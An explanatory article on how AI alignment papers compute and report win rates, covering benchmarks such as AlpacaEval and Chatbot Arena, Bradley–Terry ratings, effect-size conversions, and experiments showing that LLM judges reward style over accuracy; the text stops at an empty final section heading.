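# What Win Rates Leave Out About Changes in AI Model Behavior

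## How alignment papers arrive at a win rate

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's for the same request. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, commonly use it to report whether a new training method worked. An abstract typically gives one or two of these percentages, or the number of percentage points by which one rose. Each number depends on the retrained model, the model it is compared with, the list of requests and the judge.

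### Training on preferences

Developers typically build a language model in three stages (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Finally, in preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

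Each item of preference data contains a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. The annotator may be a person or another language model. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that preference collections mix safety failures, factual errors and ignored instructions with mere differences of style, and that standard training treats every pair as equally informative. They took 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection that many papers train on, and had language models label how the two answers in each pair differed, information that most training runs don't have.

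Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty holds it near the model it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without the reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training, and widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer beyond what it was in the copy. (The literature calls this copy a "reference model" too. In an evaluation, the reference model is a different thing: the model whose answers the tested model has to beat.)

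Much current work refines DPO. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) observe that a pair affects the model less and less once the model has learned it, so they adjust one of DPO's settings during training to keep the effect near a chosen level. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on a public set of conversations, then ran their method on UltraFeedback, which took less than two hours on four processors. They then had to show how their method compared with ten others.

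### From two answers to a percentage

Most chat requests have no single right answer to grade against, but a judge who would struggle to score an answer out of 100 can often pick the better of two. According to its documentation, AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has the tested model answer every prompt on a fixed list and compares its answers with a reference model's saved answers to the same prompts. For each prompt, a program shows the judge both answers in random order, since judges can favor a position, and asks which is better. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a pair of identical answers as one half. The win rate is the average over all prompts.

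Suppose the list has 805 prompts and the judge returns 443 wins, 40 ties and 322 losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of (443 + 20) / 805, or 57.5%. Dropping the ties gives 443 / 765, or 57.9%, and dividing the 443 wins by all 805 prompts gives 55.0%. These results are close because there are few ties. With 235 wins, 400 ties and 170 losses, counting ties as half gives 54.0% and dropping them gives 58.0%. A reader who sees only "58%" can't tell that the judge called about half the pairs equal.

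Papers usually count a tie as half a win, which keeps the scale symmetric. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 57.5% into 42.5%. AlpacaEval 2.0, the current version, mostly does away with ties. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A prompt on which the judge only slightly prefers the tested model might add 0.6 of a win, so the final percentage isn't a count of wins and can't be converted back into one.

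Some papers print the counts behind the win rate. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) lists 770 wins, one tie and 34 losses on 805 prompts for a model after DPO, a win rate of 95.7%. The opponent was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022, so the figure does not mean that the model is nearly perfect. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how much the opponent and the judge matter. One version of the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 93.0% on the first AlpacaEval, which compares it with text-davinci-003, and 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge and compares it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo.

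### AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, which its makers chose to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge. According to the documentation, a full run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, while human annotators cost $300 and take about ten hours per thousand comparisons. In the first version, the GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 69% of test items, while a single human agreed with the majority of the others on 66%. Most papers that use AlpacaEval 2.0 also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. The makers advise against using the test to decide whether to release a model, because the judge may favor style over factual accuracy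 and because the test does not measure the risks a model could pose.

Arena-Hard-Auto is a smaller and harder test. Li, Chiang and colleagues built it from 200,000 prompts from real users, which they sorted by topic (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A language model rated each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the expertise it required. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500, most of them technical problems. The reference model is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It sees every pair twice, with the positions swapped, so one evaluation yields 1,000 judgments.

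Both tests are meant to predict cheaply what people would choose, and their makers checked the rankings against those from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site works. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Between April 2023 and January 2024, it collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

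A site with more than fifty models has no fixed reference model, and some pairs meet far more often than others. A plain percentage of wins would therefore reward a model for having met weak opponents. The site's answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every competitor a positive strength *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at

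$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where *u* is the logarithm of *s*. Strengths of 23 and 17, for example, give 23/40, or 57.5%, and so does any other pair of strengths in the same proportion. Since only the difference between two values of *u* matters, the analyst can fix one model's value at zero and then look for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The basic formula has no place for a tie. Analysts either split ties evenly between the two sides or move to an extended version of the model.

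The model gives each competitor a single score, which stays the same for every topic and every voter. Fang and colleagues note that it therefore cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Preference optimization uses the same formula to compare two answers to one prompt. A reward model learns scores that fit the annotators' choices under this formula, and the usual derivation of DPO also assumes it.

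The site first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced. Its name changed to LMArena and then, in January 2026, to Arena. Arena reports more than five million users a month. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still calculates ratings with Bradley–Terry and counts only votes that visitors cast before seeing the models' names.

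### Win rates in the papers of 2026

Researchers who develop new training methods rarely wait for public votes. They run automatic tests, and in 2026 they were still running the ones from 2024. AlpacaEval 2.0 is the main test in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), from June, and one of the two main tests in the October paper by Qu and colleagues. *S-SPPO* (2026) and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) add Arena-Hard. Using the old tests lets researchers put a new method's score in a table beside those of earlier methods.

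That only works while the judge stays the same. The standard judge in earlier Arena-Hard results was gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. OpenAI shut it off on 26 March 2026, according to a developer's reply to the company's *Deprecation notice*. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) names the same version as its judge for AlpacaEval 2.0. Some authors have switched to a newer judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the 805 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, and reports a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%. Qu and colleagues report 22.7% under what they call the official settings. Because the two figures come from different judges and different trained models, we can't conclude anything from the one-point gap between them.

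Qu and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 as a replacement judge on Arena-Hard, using models released by another research team. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 26.4%. After further training with DPO, it scored 16.3%. All eight preference-optimized versions scored below the supervised model, although such training raises scores on AlpacaEval 2.0. Qu and colleagues concluded that results under the new judge might not be comparable with the older ones, and left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. That choice is defensible, but the percentages don't show why the new judge marked down answers that the old tests had rewarded.

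Readers who skim the year's papers see the results in a much more compact form. Qu and colleagues raise the length-controlled win rate "from 19.2 to 22.7" on Llama-3-8B, and from 17.2 to 22.1 on Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model. The first gain is 3.5 percentage points, or 18% relative to the starting value. The abstract of *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports "+11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B" in aggregate alignment performance. Its win rates come from 425 prompts and use the fine-tuned starting model as the reference, so 50% would mean no improvement, whereas for Qu and colleagues 50% would mean matching GPT-4 Turbo. Afzali and colleagues report that a model trained with 20% of the human annotations outperforms one trained with all of them. Their measure is a win rate under another name: the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new answer above the starting model's.

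None of these sentences describes what the models do. On Llama-3-8B, the plain win rate in the paper by Qu and colleagues rises from 17.7% with DPO to 21.1% with the new method, a difference of about 27 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. An appendix compares the two methods on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and their scores are within one point of each other on all six. Whatever the judge preferred on AlpacaEval had little effect on those scores. The new model may refuse less often, explain more clearly, agree more readily with a user's mistaken claim or use more bullet points. It may also have become worse in one of these respects and improved more in another. Any of these changes could produce the same 21.1%. The objection to win rates is that they show that a judge preferred the new answers, but not what changed in them, by how much, on which requests or for whom.

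## What the mathematics of a win rate keeps and discards

A win rate is an average over prompts, over the answers that each model might give to a prompt, and over judges. Written out in full:

$$W = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \sum_{y_0} \pi_0(y_0 \mid x) \sum_j q(j)\, s_j(x, y, y_0)$$

Here *p(x)* is prompt *x*'s share of the test list, *π(y|x)* is the probability that the tested model gives answer *y*, *π₀* is the same for the reference model, and *q(j)* is the weight of judge *j*. The score *s* is, as usual, 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes the same quantity as the chance that one model beats another on a random prompt. In AlpacaEval, each model answers each prompt once and one judge compares the answers, so the win rate is in effect an average over only the 805 prompts.

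### Where, what, how much and for whom

If we sort the prompts into categories, the total is a weighted sum of the category win rates:

$$W = \sum_c w_c W_c$$

where *w* is the category's share of the prompts. Take a list of 1,000 prompts, 600 of them about writing and 400 about programming. A model that wins 60% in both categories scores 60%. So does a model that wins 80% of the writing prompts (480 wins) and 30% of the programming prompts (120 wins), although a programmer who switched to it would usually get worse answers than before. The weights matter as much as the wins. With 400 writing prompts and 600 programming prompts, the same uneven model would score 50%.

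Category win rates show where a model gained or lost, but not what changed in its answers. The 80% on writing could come from a warmer tone, longer answers, fewer refusals or fewer mistakes. Finer categories wouldn't settle it, because they group requests rather than features of the answers. To find out, someone has to measure each behavior in both models' answers, for example by counting refusals per hundred requests.

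The average can also hide how much better or worse the answers became, and for whom. If half the judges prefer the new model 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the win rate is again 60%. A test with a single language model as judge can't reveal such a split.

Even within a category, a 60% win rate can describe two very different models. The first has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, so each user gets a slightly better model. The second always wins on 60% of the prompts and always loses on the other 40%, so a user who keeps asking the kind of question it loses on gets a worse answer every time. With one judgment per prompt, the two results look alike. Running the test twice would distinguish them, because the two runs would agree on every prompt for the second model but on only 52% of prompts (0.6² + 0.4²) for the first.

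### A win counts the same whatever its size

Suppose we could score the quality of every answer on a common scale, and a new model scores one point higher than the old one on 60% of prompts and five points lower on the other 40%. The new model wins 60% of the comparisons, even though its answers are 1.4 points worse on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a similar example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each, so B wins two of the three prompts. They also prove that no training method can always pick the best available model if it uses only which answer won. The same list of wins and losses fits several different sets of preferences, and the best model depends on which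 set is the true one. A method that uses only the list must give the same output for all of them, so it will be wrong for some.

How consistently people choose an improvement doesn't reliably show how large it is. The Bradley–Terry model turns a higher share of votes into a larger gap in strength. But as Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct health advice to dangerous advice. Both improvements would win close to 100% of the votes. Most preference datasets also have only one vote per pair of answers, which is too few to estimate the share for that pair.

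Their alternative was to ask people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgments in total, and reported that each took 6–10% longer than picking a winner. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices, so the amounts contain information that the choices lack. It is less clear that they measure importance, because nobody actually paid, and an annotator who doesn't notice a medical error won't offer anything to remove it.

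Whitfill and Slocum also tracked the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) on 100 held-out pairs during a run of DPO. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started. This shows that training trades some prompts against others without information about which matter more, though a higher loss doesn't prove that the model's answer to that prompt got worse.

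### The win rate as an effect size

Statisticians have a name for a number like the win rate. An effect size tells how large a difference is, as opposed to whether a study detected one, and the *probability of superiority* is the effect size that gives the chance that a random draw from one group exceeds a random draw from another. According to *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)*, Wolfe and Hogg discussed the idea in the 1970s, and McGraw and Wong worked out how to calculate it in 1992 under the name "common language effect size". The name fits. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite a study in which people found such probabilities easier to understand and more useful than traditional effect sizes, which is a real point in favor of win rates. (Medicine has a relative of the measure, the win ratio.)

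The best-known traditional effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread around their average. Under some assumptions a win rate converts directly into *d*. Let *X*₁ be the quality of a random answer from the tested model and *X*₀ that of a random answer from the reference model. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with averages *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ and the same standard deviation *σ*, and that they are independent. Then the difference *X*₁ − *X*₀ is also normal. Its average is *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, and its variance is *σ*² + *σ*² = 2*σ*², because the variances of independent quantities add up. The tested model wins when the difference is above zero, so

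$$P(X_1 > X_0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Going the other way, *d* = √2 · Φ⁻¹(*W*). For a win rate of 60%, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, and *d* is about 0.36. A supplement to *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) has the same short proof, for a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.

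The √2 is sometimes omitted, so it's worth checking. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for psychologists, divides the sum of the two variances by two before taking the root, which gives Φ(*d*) instead of Φ(*d*/√2). In McGraw and Wong's own example, as the teaching handout *CL* reports it, young men in the United States averaged 69.7 inches in height with a standard deviation of 2.8, and young women 64.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.6. The correct formula divides the 5.4-inch gap by √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.82, and gives a 92% chance that a random man is taller than a random woman. The misprinted formula gives 98%, which doesn't match the 92% that McGraw and Wong published.

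Φ(*d*) is the share of one group that lies above the other group's average, not the probability of superiority. This share is called Cohen's U3, and the source code of a statistics package in Debian, *convert_between_common_language.R*, computes it under that name. For *d* of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives probabilities of superiority of 56%, 64% and 71%, compared with 58%, 69% and 79% for U3. A reader who mistakenly used Φ(*d*) for a win rate would convert 60% into a *d* of 0.25.

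By convention, *d* values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large, so a 60% win rate would fall between small and medium. These labels are of little use here. Lakens calls them arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a *d* of only 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. Conversely, Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes a "large" *d* of 0.8 that amounts to a blood sugar difference of 0.2 millimoles per liter, which would be negligible in many clinical settings. A tiny difference can produce a large *d* when the people in a study vary little, because *d* divides the difference by the spread.

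### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes independent draws, and win rates come from pairs. Both models answer the same prompt, and an easy prompt tends to get a good answer from each. Lakens gives the standard deviation of a difference between paired measurements. With equal spreads, it is *σ*√(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. If the differences are normal, the win rate becomes Φ(*d*/√(2(1 − *r*))). The more closely the two models' scores move together, the smaller the average improvement behind a given win rate:

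| Win rate | *d* if the scores are independent | *d* if they correlate at 0.5 | *d* if they correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 1.28 | 0.81 |

(By coincidence, the misprinted formula is right for pairs that correlate at exactly 0.5.) Two versions of one model, before and after a round of training, probably have strongly correlated scores, so a small but consistent improvement can produce a high win rate. Papers that report only the win rate omit the correlation, so readers can't tell which column applies.

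When the spreads are unequal, the scaled difference depends on whose standard deviation we divide by. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives the general formula for independent draws, Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *σ*²)), where *μ* is the difference in averages divided by the first group's standard deviation and *σ* is the second group's standard deviation as a multiple of the first's. A scaled difference of 0.36 means a 60% win rate if the spreads are equal, but 55% if the reference model's standard deviation is three times the other model's.

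Converting a win rate to *d* is most misleading when the differences are lopsided. In the earlier example, with one point gained on 60% of prompts and five points lost on 40%, the differences average −1.4, with a standard deviation of 2.94. A bell curve with those values would give a win rate of 32%. The actual win rate is 60%, so someone who converted it to *d* would conclude that the average change was positive when it was negative.

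Ruscio and Gera (2013) write in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* that the measure's advantages include not needing normal data and being barely affected by outliers. This robustness to outliers is useful for many purposes, such as when an extreme value is a recording error. But it also hides a model's one disastrous answer in a thousand.

### Percentage points and relative changes

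If a model used to give dangerous advice in 2% of its answers and now does so in 1%, its developers can correctly report either "50% fewer" dangerous answers or a drop of one percentage point. A fall from 40% to 20% is also "50% fewer", but it is a drop of 20 points, which means 200 fewer dangerous answers per thousand rather than 10.

There is a good case for relative changes. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, recommend them for quantities that can't be negative, have a true zero and change by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. If a drug cuts an enzyme's speed from 100 to 50 units in one system and from 50 to 25 in another, it has had the same effect in both, and the difference in units doesn't matter. A training method might work like this on a fault, removing half of the cases wherever it starts. The ratio then describes the method, while the difference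 in points shows how many bad answers the change prevented for users. Readers can calculate both from the starting and final rates.

Relative changes in a win rate itself are harder to defend. Motulsky and colleagues use temperature as their counterexample. 200 °C is not twice as hot as 100 °C, because 0 °C doesn't mean "no heat". Similarly, "no difference" is a win rate of 50%, not 0%. A relative change also depends on whether we count wins or losses. The gain that Qu and colleagues reported on Llama-3-8B is 18% if we count wins, but 4% if we count losses (which fell from 80.8% to 77.3%). The change in percentage points is the same either way.

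A large relative change in behavior can also barely change the win rate. Suppose a new model gives the same answers as the old one on 990 of 1,000 prompts and no longer gives dangerous advice on the other 10. A judge who notices all 10 improvements would record 10 wins and 990 ties, for a win rate of 50.5%. Now suppose another model starts using bullet points, and the judge mildly prefers its answers on 60% of prompts and the old model's on the rest, for a win rate of 60%. Ranking the two changes by win rate would put the bullet points far ahead of the reduction in dangerous advice.

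### The theorem in favor of win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) gave the strongest reason to use a win rate despite how much it leaves out. In *Preference learning made easy*, they proved that if preference data are all we have, a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both what the judges prefer and how often each case comes up.

They consider any rule *φ* that assigns a single number to a model. The rule may use the distribution of prompts, an opponent to compare the model with, and the probability that the judge prefers one given answer to another. They then impose two conditions.

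The first is *preference-consistency*. Suppose there is only one prompt, and the model and its opponent each have one fixed answer to it. Then *φ* must equal *h(p)*, where *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer and *h* is some strictly increasing function. An answer that the judge prefers more often must therefore get a higher mark.

The second is *prevalence-consistency*. If a model behaves like model 1 with probability *a* and like model 2 with probability *b* = 1 − *a*, its mark must be the same mixture of their marks:

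$$\varphi(a\,\pi_1 + b\,\pi_2) = a\,\varphi(\pi_1) + b\,\varphi(\pi_2)$$

The same must hold when we mix two sets of prompts, and when we mix two opponents.

Together, the conditions leave only one possible form:

$$\varphi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(p(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where each 𝔼 stands for an average, over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers. The proof is short. The first condition fixes the mark for a single prompt with one fixed answer on each side. Any other situation is a mixture of such simple cases, weighted by how often each occurs, and the second condition says that the mark for a mixture is the weighted average of the marks for its parts. Conversely, any rule of this form meets both conditions, since averages combine in just this way. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary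 win rate.

Both conditions are reasonable, and alternative measures violate them. Some researchers measure how often a model scores the preferred answer in a stored pair above the other one, which gives weight to answers the model might never produce. The DPO loss has a similar weakness, and a model with a lower loss can have a lower win rate. In a small example with three possible answers, Zhang and Ranganath construct one model with a loss of 0.51 and a win rate of 54%, and another with a loss of 0.78 and a win rate of 67%.

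The theorem covers less than the title of the paper suggests (its subtitle is "Everything should be understood through win rate"). For a start, it leaves *h* open, and different choices can rank models differently. Suppose the judge prefers model A's answers with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and model B's with probability 0.99 on half of them and 0.2 on the other half. The ordinary win rate puts A just ahead, 60% to 59.5%. If *h* is instead the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), B is far ahead, 1.60 to 0.41. This second choice isn't exotic: if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, it ranks models in the same order as the average reward that RLHF tries to raise. (Judges need not follow it, and their preferences may even run in cycles.)

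The theorem also assumes a rule that returns one number, so it can't be used to judge whether one number is enough. It is compatible with reporting more than one. When applied to prompts, the second condition is the formula for category win rates from earlier in this section, and each category win rate satisfies the theorem for its own category.

Prevalence-consistency weights each prompt by its frequency. That suits a developer who wants to know how a model does on typical requests, but one who worries about rare requests for help with a weapon has reason to weight them far above their frequency. The theorem allows this only if the developer adds more such requests to the list.

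Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to what can matter "based on preference data alone", and their proof doesn't show that such data capture everything people care about. If judges can't tell that an answer contains a false statement, the statement has no effect on *p*, and no choice of *h* will make the win rate reflect it.

Sood defends win rates on more practical grounds. They discard the size of a difference, but the sizes that a judge reports may not be worth keeping. He reanalyzed 480 answers that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had scored between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1-nano had given exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.39) with those of a stronger model, GPT-5. Its scores were more useful for ranking. When it scored two answers differently, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 74% of the time.

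Agreement was higher still, at 22 of 26, when both answers responded to the same prompt and the small judge model didn't call a tie. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because 18 of the 26 comparisons involved a model labeled "unhelpful", and the judge got all of those right. It got only four of the other eight right. The sample is tiny, but close comparisons are the ones that matter when a paper compares a new training method with last year's. Sood himself says that win rates are not enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

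### Votes and average benefit

When many people vote, a win rate also has to combine their preferences, and it does so without accounting for how much each person cares. Economists usually describe how much people care with utility, a number for how much a person benefits from an outcome. A common benchmark is average utility across all users. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies it with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of rationality, that society's choices do too, that society treats everyone alike, and that it is indifferent whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

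Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a method that sees only votes can fall short of this benchmark. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the benefit they could have had. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

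$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with separate utilities for each user. The number *β* sets how reliably votes follow utility. At *β* = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

A numerical example illustrates their main construction. Suppose that *β* is 5 and that 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 80% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The 20% vote for A almost every time. The 80% have such a weak preference for B that they still vote for A 38% of the time. A therefore gets 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8%, or 50% of the votes. By win rate, the answers are equally good, but the average utility of A is 0.20, two and a half times B's 0.08. If the first group were 19% of users, A would narrowly lose the vote but still have more than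 twice the average utility of B.

This happens because the formula levels off as a vote approaches certainty. The people who prefer A have ten times as much at stake as the others, but their preference shifts their votes only 49 percentage points from a coin toss, compared with 12 for the others.

Gölz and colleagues show that this limits every method that gets one vote per user, even with an unlimited number of users. No such method can guarantee a distortion below

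$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at *β* = 5. One method reaches this limit: Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no rival mix beats more than half the time. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large *β* their distortion is at least about *β*, twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with *β* once we include the penalty that holds a model near its starting point. Chatbot Arena fits its ratings in the same way as RLHF fits its reward model, so the same bound applies there. The top-ranked model could give users several times less benefit on average than a model further down.

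These are worst cases, so they don't measure how wrong actual rankings are. A win rate still limits how much less people can benefit, on average, from the winning model. At *β* = 5, if one model beats another at least half the time, its average utility is at least 39% of the other's. This limit is loose, and it gets looser as *β* grows.

Average utility doesn't show who benefits. In the example with two answers, choosing A maximizes average utility, but 80% of users get nothing from it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers average utility across the whole population but not within any group of users. Serving every group is difficult when groups overlap, because a person may belong to several but gets answers from only one model.

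## Experiments that alter answers and watch the judge

A win rate can rise while quality falls, depending on what judges reward. Researchers can test what judges reward by changing one property of the answers, such as tone or length, and having the judge compare the edited answers with the same reference answers as before. If nothing else about the answers changed, that property explains any change in the win rate.

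### A wrong fact, a shorter answer and a rude tone

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on Arena-Hard-Auto. The researchers started with answers from the highest-scoring model in their study, a version of Llama-3-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the answers in three ways: with as few different words as possible, as briefly as possible, and in a sarcastic tone. For a fourth version, they changed one salient fact in each answer by hand, for example by changing a claim that a condition always held to a claim that it never held.

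GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, because the usual one cost too much. Feuer and colleagues reported each loss as a share of the model's original score. The last column below shows what the losses would mean for a model that started with a 40% win rate.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost | Win rate after starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% | 36.8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% | 34.8% |
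| Compressed | 63% | 14.8% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 1.6% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judge marks answers down heavily for unusual style and fairly lightly for major factual errors. They think factual errors should carry the larger penalty, since sarcasm makes an answer slightly less helpful while a false claim makes it dishonest.

The edits differed greatly in size, though. One sample answer explains at length how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The wrong version changes only one sentence, which now advises against normalizing the data. The sarcastic version mocks the reader in almost every line, because GPT-4o-mini was told to be as rude as possible and to annoy the reader. Many people would prefer a polite answer with one bad sentence. So the experiment doesn't show that tone matters seven times as much to the judge as accuracy.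 Testing that would require comparing one wrong sentence with one sarcastic sentence, or an answer that is wrong throughout with one that is sarcastic throughout.

Compression also removed content. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to delete "helpful tips" and all comments in computer code. In the sample, the original answer explains what each PDF tool is for, while the short version only names the tools. Part of the 63% may therefore reflect a judge correctly detecting that useful content was missing.

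The 13% figure is informative even without a comparison, because a reader who saw a model's win rate fall from 40% to 35% would be unlikely to guess that every answer now contained a salient error.

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one test, tried only a few kinds of edit, left most of the editing to a language model and worked only in English. They advise against assuming that all tests judged by a language model have the same biases.

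*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a stricter method than earlier work. Four of its seven types of edit leave the answer identical and change only what surrounds it, such as the stated source. For the other three, a language model rewrites the answer, and the rewriting made no measurable difference to human raters' judgments of its quality. This check makes it much harder to attribute a change in the judge's score to lost content.

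### Five criteria and one general impression

Asking the judge for several verdicts may reveal changes that an overall verdict hides. Feuer and colleagues had judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before choosing an overall winner. They defined each criterion and told the judges to keep the criteria separate and not to favor longer answers, but didn't say how to weigh the criteria.

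Each tested model then had six scores, one per criterion and one overall. Feuer and colleagues calculated how closely each criterion's score correlated with the overall score across models. They repeated this with four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

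A judge that favors an answer may mark it up on everything, so this result doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. Feuer and colleagues looked into this possibility with a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many ratings. In GPT-4o's judgments, style, completeness and correctness all depended about equally on a single factor, though correctness also varied somewhat on its own. To a large extent, GPT-4o gave an answer the same mark for style as for correctness. Separate marks from one judge may therefore add little to the overall verdict, and finding out whether a model makes fewer false claims requires checking the claims.

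The ranking of the models hardly changed when Feuer and colleagues replaced the Arena-Hard prompts with questions from non-technical internet forums such as AskHistorians. They suspect that the judge responds to something largely unrelated to the subject of the questions. The result is consistent with a judge that rewards style, but a model that is better at everything would also rank high on both sets of questions.

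Human annotators also often prefer an answer for reasons other than truthfulness. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on several criteria. They judged the two answers equally truthful in 72% of comparisons but called an overall tie in only 14%, so in more than half of all comparisons they picked a winner without seeing any difference in truthfulness. In 10% of comparisons, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Ties on truthfulness ranged from 28% of comparisons in Yoruba to 99% in Spanish. Most of the English prompts, which make up more than half of the benchmark, came from a selection that avoided questions requiring expert knowledge, so errors may matter more often elsewhere.

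### How the length-controlled win rate works

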